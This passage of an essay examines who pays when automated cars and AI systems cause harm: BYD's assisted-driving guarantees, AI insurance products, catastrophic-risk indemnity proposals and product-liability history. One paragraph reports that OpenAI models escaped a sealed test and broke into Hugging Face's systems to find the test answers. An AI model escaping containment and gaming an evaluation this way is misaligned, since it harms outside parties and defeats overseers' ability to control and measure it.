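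There is better evidence that responsibility for crashes made Mercedes restrict its product. Drive Pilot's first top speed in Germany was set by law, because the international rule for Level 3 originally had a limit of 60 km/h. But the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, and Mercedes waited two more years before raising Drive Pilot's top speed to only 95 km/h. Meanwhile it was preparing much faster systems that the driver had to supervise. One would expect this from a company that pays for more of the crashes at Level 3 than at Level 2, but also from engineers who know that a driver watching a film can't rescue a failing system. Product liability law would also have made Mercedes careful without the pledge.

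The low cost of the pledges is easier to show. Volvo's pledge cost nothing because no car on sale qualified. If 1,000 owners each used Drive Pilot for 500 miles of traffic jams a year, and it crashed as often as the human drivers in the Waymo study, Mercedes would pay about $59 per car, or $59,000 in all, at the same invented costs per claim. It charged US customers $2,500 a year for the system. Even if Drive Pilot were five times as dangerous as a human driver, claims would use only about an eighth of the subscription fee.

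A pledge would matter more if people used the system for most of their driving. At 10,000 miles a year, the same crash rate would cost the company $1,180 per car annually, or about $1.2 billion for a million cars. Cutting crashes by about 90%, as Waymo did, would then save over $1 billion a year, enough to pay for a lot of engineering. Mercedes paused Drive Pilot long before its use reached that scale.

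## BYD and the Chinese guarantees for assisted driving

On 9 July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for accidents during self-parking in China. It had already sold more than a million cars with its driver-assistance system, DiPilot or "God's Eye". ChinaEVHome's *BYD Promises Full Liability Coverage for L4-Equivalent Smart Parking System* (2025) reports that BYD considered its self-parking comparable to Level 4. If a malfunction or software error caused the accident, the promise covered repairs, other people's property and injuries, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *China's BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025). Owners could claim through BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, and second-hand owners had the same cover.

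BYD (2026) extended the promise on 28 May 2026 to city navigation, which steers the car through ordinary streets and handles traffic lights, roundabouts and lane changes. The cover is free, has no cap and lasts one year. It starts on delivery for cars bought before 28 May 2027, and existing owners get it when they upgrade their software. BYD pays only if the driver was following the system's rules, and only for direct losses, meaning repairs and what the owner or driver owes others for damage and injuries.

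BYD's city guarantee doesn't cover taxis and other commercial vehicles, or the use of highway navigation, adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Drivers have to pass a test in BYD's app before they first use the system. The guarantee is free, but only cars with God's Eye A or B qualify. God's Eye A comes on luxury models, and B is an option that costs 12,000 yuan (about $1,700).

### Paying for a driver who must still supervise

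City navigation is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and is legally responsible for a crash. Gasgoo's *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent* reports that China's Supreme People's Court confirmed this in early 2026. In one case, a driver who switched on the system while drunk and moved to the passenger seat was still guilty of dangerous driving.

BYD has agreed to pay for mistakes that its customers had a duty to catch, whereas Mercedes made its pledge only for a Level 3 system. According to EVMagz, BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, called this "taking on Level 3 and Level 4 liability early" and said it showed absolute confidence in the technology.

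BYD can take over the bill but not the legal responsibility. Criminal penalties and licence points remain the driver's problem.

### How a claim works

慧保天下's *比亚迪免费、无上限兜底智驾高阶功能风险* (2026), from a Chinese insurance trade outlet, and Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* describe the procedure:

1. The driver calls the police, who decide who was at fault.
2. The owner reports the crash to both BYD and their own insurer, but doesn't let the insurer pay yet.
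3. The owner takes the car to a BYD dealer for an inspection.
4. BYD's technical department decides whether the crash qualifies, usually within 24 to 48 hours.
5. If it does, BYD pays and the owner withdraws the insurance claim. If it doesn't, the insurance claim goes ahead as usual.

BYD pays under its guarantee only after two separate findings. The police must first find the BYD driver at least partly to blame, because otherwise the driver owes nothing. BYD must then find that the driver was using the system properly and that the system caused the crash.

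A case from August 2026 shows both decisions. A BYD Tang L with God's Eye B scraped a car that was coming out of a car park, and the police found the Tang's driver fully at fault. On the afternoon of Thursday 20 August, the dealer helped submit the dashcam footage, photographs and data from the car. BYD accepted the claim on Monday morning because the driver hadn't pulled at the wheel, pressed a pedal or taken both hands off the wheel. Both cars then went in for repair at BYD's expense.

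This is one owner's experience, retold by a blogger in 快科技's *博主分享比亚迪智驾兜底案例* (2026), which doesn't give the cost of the repairs. The blogger noticed that the dealer's staff weren't used to such claims and took this as a sign that the system rarely crashes. The staff could equally have been unused to them because few owners claim, or because the guarantee was less than three months old.

BYD handled an earlier claim even faster. On 29 May, the day after the launch, a Denza (one of BYD's brands) scraped the car in front in Shenzhen. The owner posted about it online, and BYD had agreed to pay by the following afternoon. BYD had good reason to be quick and generous while the industry was watching, so the case is weak evidence of how it will treat later claims.

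### BYD decides whether BYD pays

慧保天下 objects that BYD writes the rules, judges each accident and pays the claims, with no outside body involved and no published criteria. BYD saves money by refusing a claim, but an angry owner with a large following could cost it more than the repair. The owners most at risk of refusal are probably those with complicated crashes, where the system handed back control at the last moment and a refusal would look reasonable to outsiders.

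The criteria matter because a driver who is unsure of them may not take over when they should. *智驾兜底政策* (孟, 2026) quotes a post from someone who would want to take over if the system went wrong but was afraid of losing the cover. The two published cases don't settle whether braking forfeits it. The Denza's owner braked during the collision and BYD still paid, but in the August case the blogger listed braking among the actions that break the rules.

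Suppose a driver sees that the car isn't slowing down. Braking by hand would prevent the crash four times out of five, but if it failed, BYD might refuse to pay for 20,000 yuan of damage. Braking therefore has an expected cost of 4,000 yuan, while doing nothing costs nothing. Hardly anyone would work this out in half a second, and most people would brake to avoid getting hurt, but a guarantee for a supervised system still shouldn't penalise the driver for supervising it.

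XPeng, a competing carmaker, extends its cover for several driving features to five seconds after the system disengages, so a driver who grabs the wheel just before a crash is still covered.

BYD's conditions also partly address double moral hazard, since a driver who lets go of the wheel loses the cover. But it is easier to check whether drivers are holding the wheel than whether they are paying attention. *车险如何跟上智驾* (网易, 2026), an article from Liaowang, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, reports that some owners of Level 2 cars look at their phones while navigation is on, and that some use weights to make the car register hands on the wheel when there are none.

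### From 21% to 93%

BYD says that use of self-parking rose from 21% to 93% after the guarantee, with accident rates close to zero (China Daily, *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents*, 2026). If the guarantee caused the rise in use, it had a large effect on customers' behaviour.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. On 28 July 2025, less than three weeks after the promise, BYD's Yang Dongsheng gave different figures. He said use of assisted parking had risen from 30–40% to over 60%, according to KrASIA's *BYD says it will stay the course on assisted and smart driving*. The starting points don't match, and BYD doesn't seem to have explained what the percentages measure. They could be the share of owners who have ever tried the feature or the share of all parking.

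BYD also sent a major software update to all 21 of its assisted-driving models that month, so some owners may have started using self-parking because it had improved. Yang said that use of city navigation had grown from 10% to 20–30% when BYD gave no guarantee for it. In proportion, its use had grown at least as fast as that of self-parking, which BYD did guarantee.

More use can mean more accidents even when each use becomes safer. Suppose the percentages are shares of all parking, and that a million cars each park 1,000 times a year. The cars then park themselves 210 million times a year before the guarantee and 930 million times after it. Suppose also that better software halves the accident rate, from 1 per million uses to 0.5. The total depends on how often people have accidents when they park for themselves:

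| Accidents per year | At 21% use | At 93% use |
|---|---|---|
| While the car parks itself | 210 | 465 |
| While drivers park, at 5 per million | 3,950 | 350 |
| **Total if drivers have 5 per million** | **4,160** | **815** |
| While drivers park, at 0.3 per million | 237 | 21 |
| **Total if drivers have 0.3 per million** | **447** | **486** |

Accidents during self-parking more than double in both cases, but total parking accidents rise only if drivers parking by themselves have fewer than about 0.35 accidents per million attempts. At that rate, someone who parked 1,000 times a year would go some 2,800 years between accidents, and real drivers have them far more often. If BYD's accident rate is anywhere near what it says, more self-parking has probably reduced the total.

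City navigation is harder to judge because its safety depends on both the system and the person supervising it. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them, which gives one crash per million kilometres. If better software halves the number of mistakes, but drivers who feel protected relax and miss three in 1,000, the crash rate rises to 1.5 per million kilometres. If people also use the system three times as much, there are 4.5 times as many crashes as at the start.

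BYD could settle much of this with figures it must already have, but it doesn't appear to have published the number of claims, refusals or crashes, the amount it has paid, or the accident rate before and after either guarantee. "Close to zero" is too vague to show whether the rate fell. Deep News' *BYD's Intelligent Parking Accident Probability Less Than One in a Million* (2025) at least reports an upper limit from BYD's head of public relations, Li Yunfei. But he gave it in August 2025, a month after the promise, so it may describe how safe self-parking was before the promise.

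### Huawei, XPeng and Xiaomi

Competitors had offered cover for assisted driving before BYD did. 慧保天下 counted at least 12 carmakers with such schemes. Customers had to pay for each scheme, though many were free for the first year. Avatr's cap of 6 million yuan was one of the highest.

Less than a month after BYD's announcement, Huawei, which supplies driving systems to several carmakers, extended its cover through its subsidiary Yinwang to city and highway navigation as well as parking. The cover lasts one year for existing customers and up to three years for new ones. It seems to differ from BYD's, although Gasgoo described it as mirroring BYD's. 车市小喇叭's *辅助驾驶进入“责任竞争”阶段，兜底机制需要看清细节和责任主体* (2026) explains that Huawei's customers must claim on their own insurance first, though the account openly prefers BYD's approach.

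| | Price | Cap | Does the owner's own policy pay first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYD, city navigation | Free with God's Eye A or B | None | No |
| Huawei | Included in a driving package with a list price of 36,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan for damage to the car | Yes |
| XPeng | 239 yuan a year | 1 million yuan | Yes |

车市小喇叭 also mentions Xiaomi, which worked with an insurer on its scheme, but gives no price or cap. It says most schemes of this type have a cap and pay only after the owner's own insurance has paid.

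The last column of the table matters more than the caps. If a crash costs 60,000 yuan and the owner's policy covers all of it, BYD pays the full amount under its guarantee. Under the XPeng or Huawei scheme, the owner's insurer pays it, the scheme pays little or nothing, and the owner may face higher premiums for years. XPeng's million-yuan cap matters only in the rare crash that exhausts the owner's policy. The company bears almost none of the loss from ordinary crashes, so the scheme gives it hardly any reason to prevent them.

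Gasgoo suggests why most competitors haven't copied BYD. Smaller companies would have to spread the cost of claims staff and large payouts over fewer cars, and many buy their driving software from suppliers, so they can't easily fix its mistakes. A guarantee would make such a company pay for crashes it can do little to prevent. Cao Guangping, a consultant quoted by Gasgoo, sees the guarantees partly as a defence against Tesla bringing Full Self-Driving to China.

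### Complaints and the official response

Gasgoo's *The "Three Hurdles" of Smart Driving Insurance* (November 2026) described an owner whose car was scraped while navigation was on. His cover required him to claim on his own insurance first for any accident costing less than 10,000 yuan, and the scheme would pay only 500 yuan. Gasgoo doesn't say which company's terms these were. He also needed a police report for a minor accident involving no other car, and nobody would compensate him for the fall in the car's value. "I assumed automakers launching these policies had confidence in their products," he said. He had taken the cover as a sign that the system was good, but a company with a bad system could have offered the same cover at very little cost.

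Outright refusals seem less common, at least where an independent body checks the data. The Shanghai Motor Vehicle Inspection Center runs a system that serves 180,000 cars from three brands. The centre can use vehicle logs and dashcam footage to determine within minutes whether an accident qualifies. It issued more than 500 reports in 2025 and approved 95% of claims, refusing about 25. It tells each rejected customer the reason, but its director didn't give the usual reasons when he presented these figures at a conference. Approved claims can also pay little, as with the owner in Gasgoo's story, who qualified for 500 yuan.

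Owners who want to challenge a decision have trouble getting the evidence. 孟 reports that a court refused to give one owner the raw data from the car because it involved trade secrets. According to the same article, the China Consumers Association received four times as many complaints about automated-driving features in 2025 as the year before, and access to data was one of the three main subjects.

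Chinese regulators had begun to act before the November complaints. A mandatory standard published in July 2026 requires cars with combined driver assistance to record what the system decided, what the driver did and when the driver took over. A draft road traffic law would let the police obtain a car's data. But Liaowang points out that no rule yet clearly requires carmakers to give the data to owners, who must prove a defect if they sue. In March, Beijing's financial regulator began developing an insurance policy for cars from Level 2 to Level 4. 慧保天下 expects outside specialists to judge the cause of accidents under that policy, which would deal with the publication's main objection to BYD's scheme. None of these measures sets a minimum payment, so a 500-yuan payout would still be allowed.

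### Safer cars or more customers

BYD has been open about wanting drivers to use assisted driving more. Wang said at the launch that the hardest part of promoting it was that users "don't dare" to use it, as 快科技's *比亚迪解释什么才是真兜底* (2026) reports. Even after allowing for the software update, the figures from 21% to 93% are decent evidence that the parking guarantee helped increase use.

More use might indirectly lead to better engineering. Gasgoo's *BYD "Underwrites" City Navigation* describes a cycle in which drivers who trust the system use it more, and their driving gives BYD data to improve it. This is plausible, but BYD says its cars already produce data from over 200 million kilometres a day, so another million may add little. This mechanism is also different from liability, since a company could get the same data by cutting the price.

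The guarantee's direct incentive to invest in safety looks modest. PICC, a large Chinese insurer, put the average loss per car in assisted-driving accidents at 47,000 yuan in 2025. The Shanghai centre's figures amount to about one claim a year for every 360 cars. If BYD's customers claimed at that rate, the guarantee would cost about 130 yuan per car a year, roughly 1% of the price of God's Eye B. Not all of BYD's 3.15 million assisted-driving cars qualify, but even if they did, halving the number of crashes would save the company about 205 million yuan a year. BYD says it will invest more than 100 billion yuan in assisted driving. Spread over ten years, that investment would be nearly 50 times the annual saving.

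The guarantee's one-year term further weakens BYD's incentive to invest in safety. BYD hasn't said whether it will renew the cover, charge for it or let it lapse, so an improvement that takes three years to develop may come too late to reduce claims.

BYD claims that its technology makes driving safer. McDee (2026) reported the company's figures in *BYD claims assisted driving slashes accident rates by over 80%*, four days before the city guarantee. That guarantee can't explain how safe the system already was in May 2026, because BYD hadn't yet made it, though the parking guarantee might have contributed. Drivers may also switch the system on mostly where driving is easy, which would make it look safer by comparison.

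BYD pays for crashes during city navigation but not highway navigation, which allows a better test of whether the guarantee affects engineers' priorities. The same engineers presumably work on both, so if crashes per million kilometres have fallen faster in the city than on the highway since May 2026, the guarantee may have changed what they work on. BYD records every kilometre and could publish the comparison.

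## Insurers, and losses larger than the developer can pay

A developer can pay indemnity claims out of its own money or buy insurance. The choice matters for safety because an insured developer no longer loses money each time a claim comes in. The developer in the earlier example could spend nothing, $2 million or $5 million a year on safety, leaving expected harm of $20 million, $10 million or $6 million. Suppose it has promised to pay for all the harm, and that insurers charge only what they expect to pay out. The table shows its total yearly cost in millions of dollars, with its cheapest option in bold.

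| How the developer pays claims | Spends 0 | Spends 2 | Spends 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own money | 20 | 12 | **11** |
| Insurance at a fixed premium | **20** | 22 | 25 |
| Insurance, premium falls by half of the harm prevented | 20 | **17** | 18 |
| Insurance, premium equals the expected harm | 20 | 12 | **11** |

An insurer that can't see how careful the developer is will assume it takes no care and charge $20 million whatever it spends on safety, so the developer spends nothing. If the premium falls by the full amount of harm that safety work prevents, the developer invests in safety as though it had no insurance. The insurer could also make the $5 million of safety work a condition of cover, if it can check that the developer has done it.

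Large developers seem to carry most of the risk themselves. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for 600 lawsuits like the one over the study guides, but only a fifth of the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds.

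Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive preserves the parent's incentive to invest in safety, since the parent still bears the loss, but no outsider inspects the parent. The shortage of insurance is a problem for developers, but it leaves them with a strong reason to prevent claims, at least those they could afford to pay.

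### Insurers as private regulators

In 2012 the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do much of a regulator's job. To price a risk, an insurer has to find out which firms are likely to cause harm and which precautions are worth paying for. It can then charge careless firms more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that an insurer also gains from making its customers safer after it has sold them a policy, because it keeps whatever part of the premium it doesn't pay out.

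Nuclear power is probably the best example. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants it covers and adds surcharges to premiums based on what the inspectors find. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The US government's estimate was once in 20,000 years, and later accident data showed that the insurers had been closer.

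Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, has an interest in the question because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. But he accepts that insurance makes firms less careful unless insurers work to prevent it. He argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only where firms had poor incentives to begin with. He thinks this is true of frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, because they are racing each other for market share and their competitors benefit from any safety research they do.

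A liability insurer wants to prevent claims, which isn't the same as preventing harm. If a lawyer can stop as many payouts as a safety engineer for less money, the insurer will prefer the lawyer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes this happening after cyberattacks. Lawyers supplied by the insurer have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

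### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches and other attacks on computer systems. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), this mostly didn't happen. Insurers rarely inspected their customers' computers and relied on long questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Because the answers revealed so little, most insurers based the premium on the company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid the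 same as before, as in the fixed-premium row of the table.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to go the same way. Companies don't have to report most AI failures, the technology changes too fast for old claims to be a good guide to new ones, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. They add that brokers and clients push insurers to keep their assessments light, so a thorough insurer risks losing business to a lax one.

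Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require controls such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout also argues that even crude premiums do some good, because they rise with the amount of business a company does. But if a developer pays 2% of its revenue in premiums, it pays twice as much when it doubles its sales and saves nothing when it halves its model's error rate. Such a premium might slow the industry down, but it wouldn't make any particular model safer.

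The record of cyber insurance is probably a better guide to small policies than to large ones. An insurer won't send engineers to inspect a bookkeeping firm that wants $1 million of cover. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention, and Schwarcz and Wolff's objection about expertise is weaker for an insurer with only a handful of developers to study. So insurers are more likely to act as regulators for OpenAI than for its customers, but the market for policies that large barely exists.

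### The market in late 2026

Ordinary business insurance used to cover losses from AI by default, because insurers wrote the policies before they thought to exclude them. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have now filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. Insurers with approval don't have to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

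The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest exclusions, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose an employee of the payroll company, rather than its chatbot, had called the accountant a fraudster in an email. If the accountant's lawyer wrongly alleged that AI had written the email, the insurer could refuse to pay. Exclusions can also be hard to spot. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through definitions or application questions rather than a clause headed "AI exclusion".

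Claims over agents are even less certain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 AIUC report with co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude them (cited in Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Under such policies, the outcome of a claim may depend on small points of wording. For example, CSIS notes that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

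In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no indemnity could have helped it. It asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for its defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

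A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one that the cyber insurer Cowbell launched in November 2026 for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. The policy applies when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. It may pay for the business's own losses as well as claims by other people, including claims for bodily injury.

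The policy could therefore cover the agent's $36,000 overpayment and the injury to the electrician who followed the faulty maintenance guide, both losses that the developers' indemnities left with the payroll company. The user pays the premium in both cases. Cowbell assesses how closely the business monitors its AI tools, how much they can do without a human, and what rules govern their use. Being assessed on these factors gives the business a reason to be careful, but none measures how safe the developer made the model.

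| Product | What it covers | What the insurer checks | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | Agents' mistakes, including claims by others | Monitoring, autonomy and governance | Not reported |
| AIUC | AI agents | Certification to its own standard, with quarterly outside tests | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulations | Not reported | $25 million |
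| Munich Re's aiSure | A model missing an agreed performance target | The model's accuracy or error rate | Not reported |

AIUC and Munich Re check the AI system itself, which is more like inspecting a nuclear plant than sending out a questionnaire. AIUC also insures companies that make AI products, such as the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, so its conditions apply to companies that can change the product. Other insurers may stay closer to the cyber model. *When AI goes off-script*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's advice to insurers, suggests asking customers whether they have access controls for agents and documented policies on AI use, but a company with excellent policies could still have a bad agent.

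Better data would help insurers of either kind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make reporting compulsory, because companies have strong reasons to hide their failures.

### Ten thousand claims at once

Even an insurer with good data has trouble covering AI, because one mistake by a developer can affect all of its customers. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. The insurer can predict the total quite well if the claims arise from separate mistakes, but if they all arise from the same flaw in the model, either every customer claims or none does.

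| Source of the claims | Claims in a typical year | Claims in the worst year out of 100 | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes | About 100 | About 125 | $100 million |
| One shared flaw | 0 | 10,000 | $100 million |

The average cost is the same, but an insurer facing a shared flaw needs $10 billion available every year, and annual premiums of $100 million would take a century to add up to that. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford for one provider's mistake to turn into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

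A developer that indemnifies 10,000 customers takes on the same risk as an insurer, without the reserves that regulators make insurers hold. If all 10,000 made a $1 million claim at once, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay $30,000 towards each, and OpenAI would have to pay the rest. An uncapped indemnity is therefore worth least when all the customers need it together, as could happen if a court decided that everything a model produced infringed copyright.

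### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Shavell analysed the effect on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm worth $50 billion that might cause $500 billion of harm acts as if the harm were $50 billion, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 2% a year, and the firm could halve it by spending $3 billion. Expected harm would fall by $5 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for society. The firm's expected loss would fall by only $0.5 billion, so it doesn't spend the money. Its loss share is 0.1, even though the law holds it liable for all the harm.

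An indemnity can't raise that share. If the firm is already liable for the disaster, it stands to lose its $50 billion with or without a promise to its customers. The promise could also reduce what bystanders recover. Suppose bystanders lose $400 billion and customers lose $100 billion, and customers can recover from the firm only under the indemnity. Bystanders would share the whole $50 billion without the indemnity, but if all claims rank equally in bankruptcy, they would get only $40 billion with it, because customers would get the other $10 billion.

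Economists have pointed out that safety effectively costs a firm less than it spends, because it might have lost the money in a disaster anyway. The saving is tiny when disasters are rare. In this example, it is $30 million on $3 billion of safety work. A more serious objection is that the simple model omits firms' concern for future profits and managers' concern for their reputations.

Trout estimated in 2025 that insurers would cover a single company for at most $20 billion. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much themselves, though many AI start-ups couldn't. The largest start-ups have become much richer since then. Trout concluded that competition and overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than limited assets do. He doubted that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

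That may be right for a $20 billion disaster, but no developer could pay for one on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in other industries, which found that firms unable to pay for accidents took less care and that making them buy insurance could help.

The law would have to compel developers to buy full cover, because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to buy it. In the example, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year (2% of $500 billion), while going without insurance costs the firm an expected $1 billion. If the firm had to buy the policy, and the premium fell with the risk, its $3 billion of safety work would cut the premium by $5 billion. But $500 billion is 25 times the most Trout thinks insurers would cover.

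### A compulsory government indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government provide the missing cover. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the risk of various disasters, so a developer could pay less by making its models safer. For a disaster that killed everyone, the fee would work purely as a tax on risk, because nobody would be left to compensate.

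The government would estimate how much harm each disaster would do, then survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each one is. Nobody can check these answers against a record of past disasters, so Trout would reward honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method pays a bonus for answers that are more common than the group predicted, such as when 30% of experts choose "1 in 1,000" but the group expected only 20% to. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so.

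A developer would still want to understate the risk to reduce its fee, so Trout suggests leaving out its own answer when calculating what it owes. He would spend the fees on safety research, adding more public money to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he proposes, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million, while a project that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing more.

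Nuclear power provides a precedent for the government's role. Utilities largely refused to build commercial plants without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry private insurance and committed the government to covering larger losses. But the government's indemnity fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, which, as Trout notes, gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen the plant's size. Private insurers, by contrast, based their surcharges on inspections. The precedent is therefore better evidence for a government guarantee than for the government's ability to price one.

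A badly priced indemnity could be worse than none. Without one, the firm worth $50 billion could lose that much in a disaster. If the government promised to cover all losses and charged the same fee however careful the firm was, the firm would pay the same whether or not it prevented a disaster. Even a fee based on expert opinion would reward only precautions that the experts knew about and believed in. Developers would presumably also lobby to keep the fee low. CSIS reports a warning in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the US government's support for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy in practice and may have made the insured less careful.

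AI disasters might also be harder to define than nuclear ones. CSIS points out that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under a single regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Charging a few developers for each training run is manageable, but deciding afterwards whether a model caused a loss would be much harder.

### Making rivals pay the rest

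Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the industry pay instead of the government. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it was. US states have a similar arrangement, in which other insurers pay the policyholders of an insurance company that fails.

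In the example, the firm would pay its $50 billion and its rivals would owe the other $450 billion. Halving the risk would cut the rivals' expected losses by $4.5 billion a year, so together they would gain by paying for the firm's $3 billion of safety work or pressing the firm to do it. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety research and perhaps form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout also favours a mutual, because policyholders who pay for each other's accidents have good reason to prevent them.

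Under the Price-Anderson Act, all nuclear operators contribute to a shared fund after a large enough accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* outlines an AI equivalent in which private cover pays roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool pays losses above that up to the low tens of billions, and the government acts as a backstop to both.

Developers may take more risks if their rivals pay. To prevent this, Friedman mainly proposes that rivals pay only after the responsible firm has used up everything it has. That firm is then no less careful than before, because its rivals cover only what victims would otherwise not have received. He concedes that bankrupting a developer might be unwise if it was close to an important safety breakthrough, and suggests alternatives such as making it repay its rivals over time.

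Monitoring may be the weaker part of the plan. If there are three rivals, each gains an average of $1.5 billion from halving the risk, so none would pay alone for the $3 billion of safety work. They would have to agree on how to split the cost and to inspect a competitor that guards its research. Friedman would exempt safety agreements from competition law, but established developers could abuse the exemption to keep newcomers out.

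His suggested formula for riskiness also resembles the nuclear fee, since it uses computing power, model size and revenue. These all measure a developer's size, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. The rivals may not have enough money either. If three of them were worth $50 billion each, they could pay at most $150 billion, which would bankrupt the whole industry and still leave $300 billion unpaid.

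Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals have little to fear.

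## Making the producer pay by law instead of by promise

Courts and legislatures can make a company pay for accidents regardless of what it has promised. In the United States, much of the law on dangerous products grew out of enterprise liability, the theory that a business should bear the losses from accidents its activity causes, even if it was not careless. Supporters of the theory thought manufacturers' promises gave people poor protection.

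### A cola bottle and a new Plymouth

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke and cut her hand badly. Another employee threw the pieces away, so she couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), most of the California Supreme Court's judges held that the jury could infer carelessness, because sound bottles don't normally explode. A history of the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, reports that the jury awarded her $2,900, after workers' compensation had paid her $42.60.

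Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The bottler had produced evidence of careful checks, and he thought letting a jury disregard such evidence in effect imposed strict liability. He wanted the court to impose it openly. Under his rule, a manufacturer would pay whenever a defect in its product injured someone, provided the product was already defective when it reached the market and the person was using it normally.

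Traynor also called it "needlessly circuitous" for injured customers to sue the shop, which then recovered its loss from the wholesaler or manufacturer. An AI indemnity creates a similar chain, in which the injured person sues the developer's customer, who then turns to the developer.

In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth as a Mother's Day present for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, something cracked under the hood, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. Under the fine print on the back of the contract, the manufacturer, Chrysler, only had to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The owner had to pay to send the part to the factory, and Chrysler decided whether it was defective.

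In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that Chrysler couldn't use this warranty to escape liability for the injury. The carmakers' trade association had written one warranty for all its members, three of which made 93.5% of the country's cars, so buyers couldn't get better terms elsewhere. The court reasoned that without competition over warranties, "the urge to be careful is not so pressing". AI developers compete over copyright indemnities, but none of the four large ones covers injuries, so their customers have about as little choice on injuries as the Henningsens did.

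Helen Henningsen hadn't signed the contract, but the court extended the protection to the buyer's family and to others using the car with his consent, as Odgers notes in *Sales*. That rule wouldn't have covered a pedestrian. California's Supreme Court adopted Traynor's view in 1963 and extended it to bystanders in 1969.

### Prevention, spreading and fairness

The law professor Guido Calabresi made the best-known version of the argument from prevention in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which often means making whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply pay for it.

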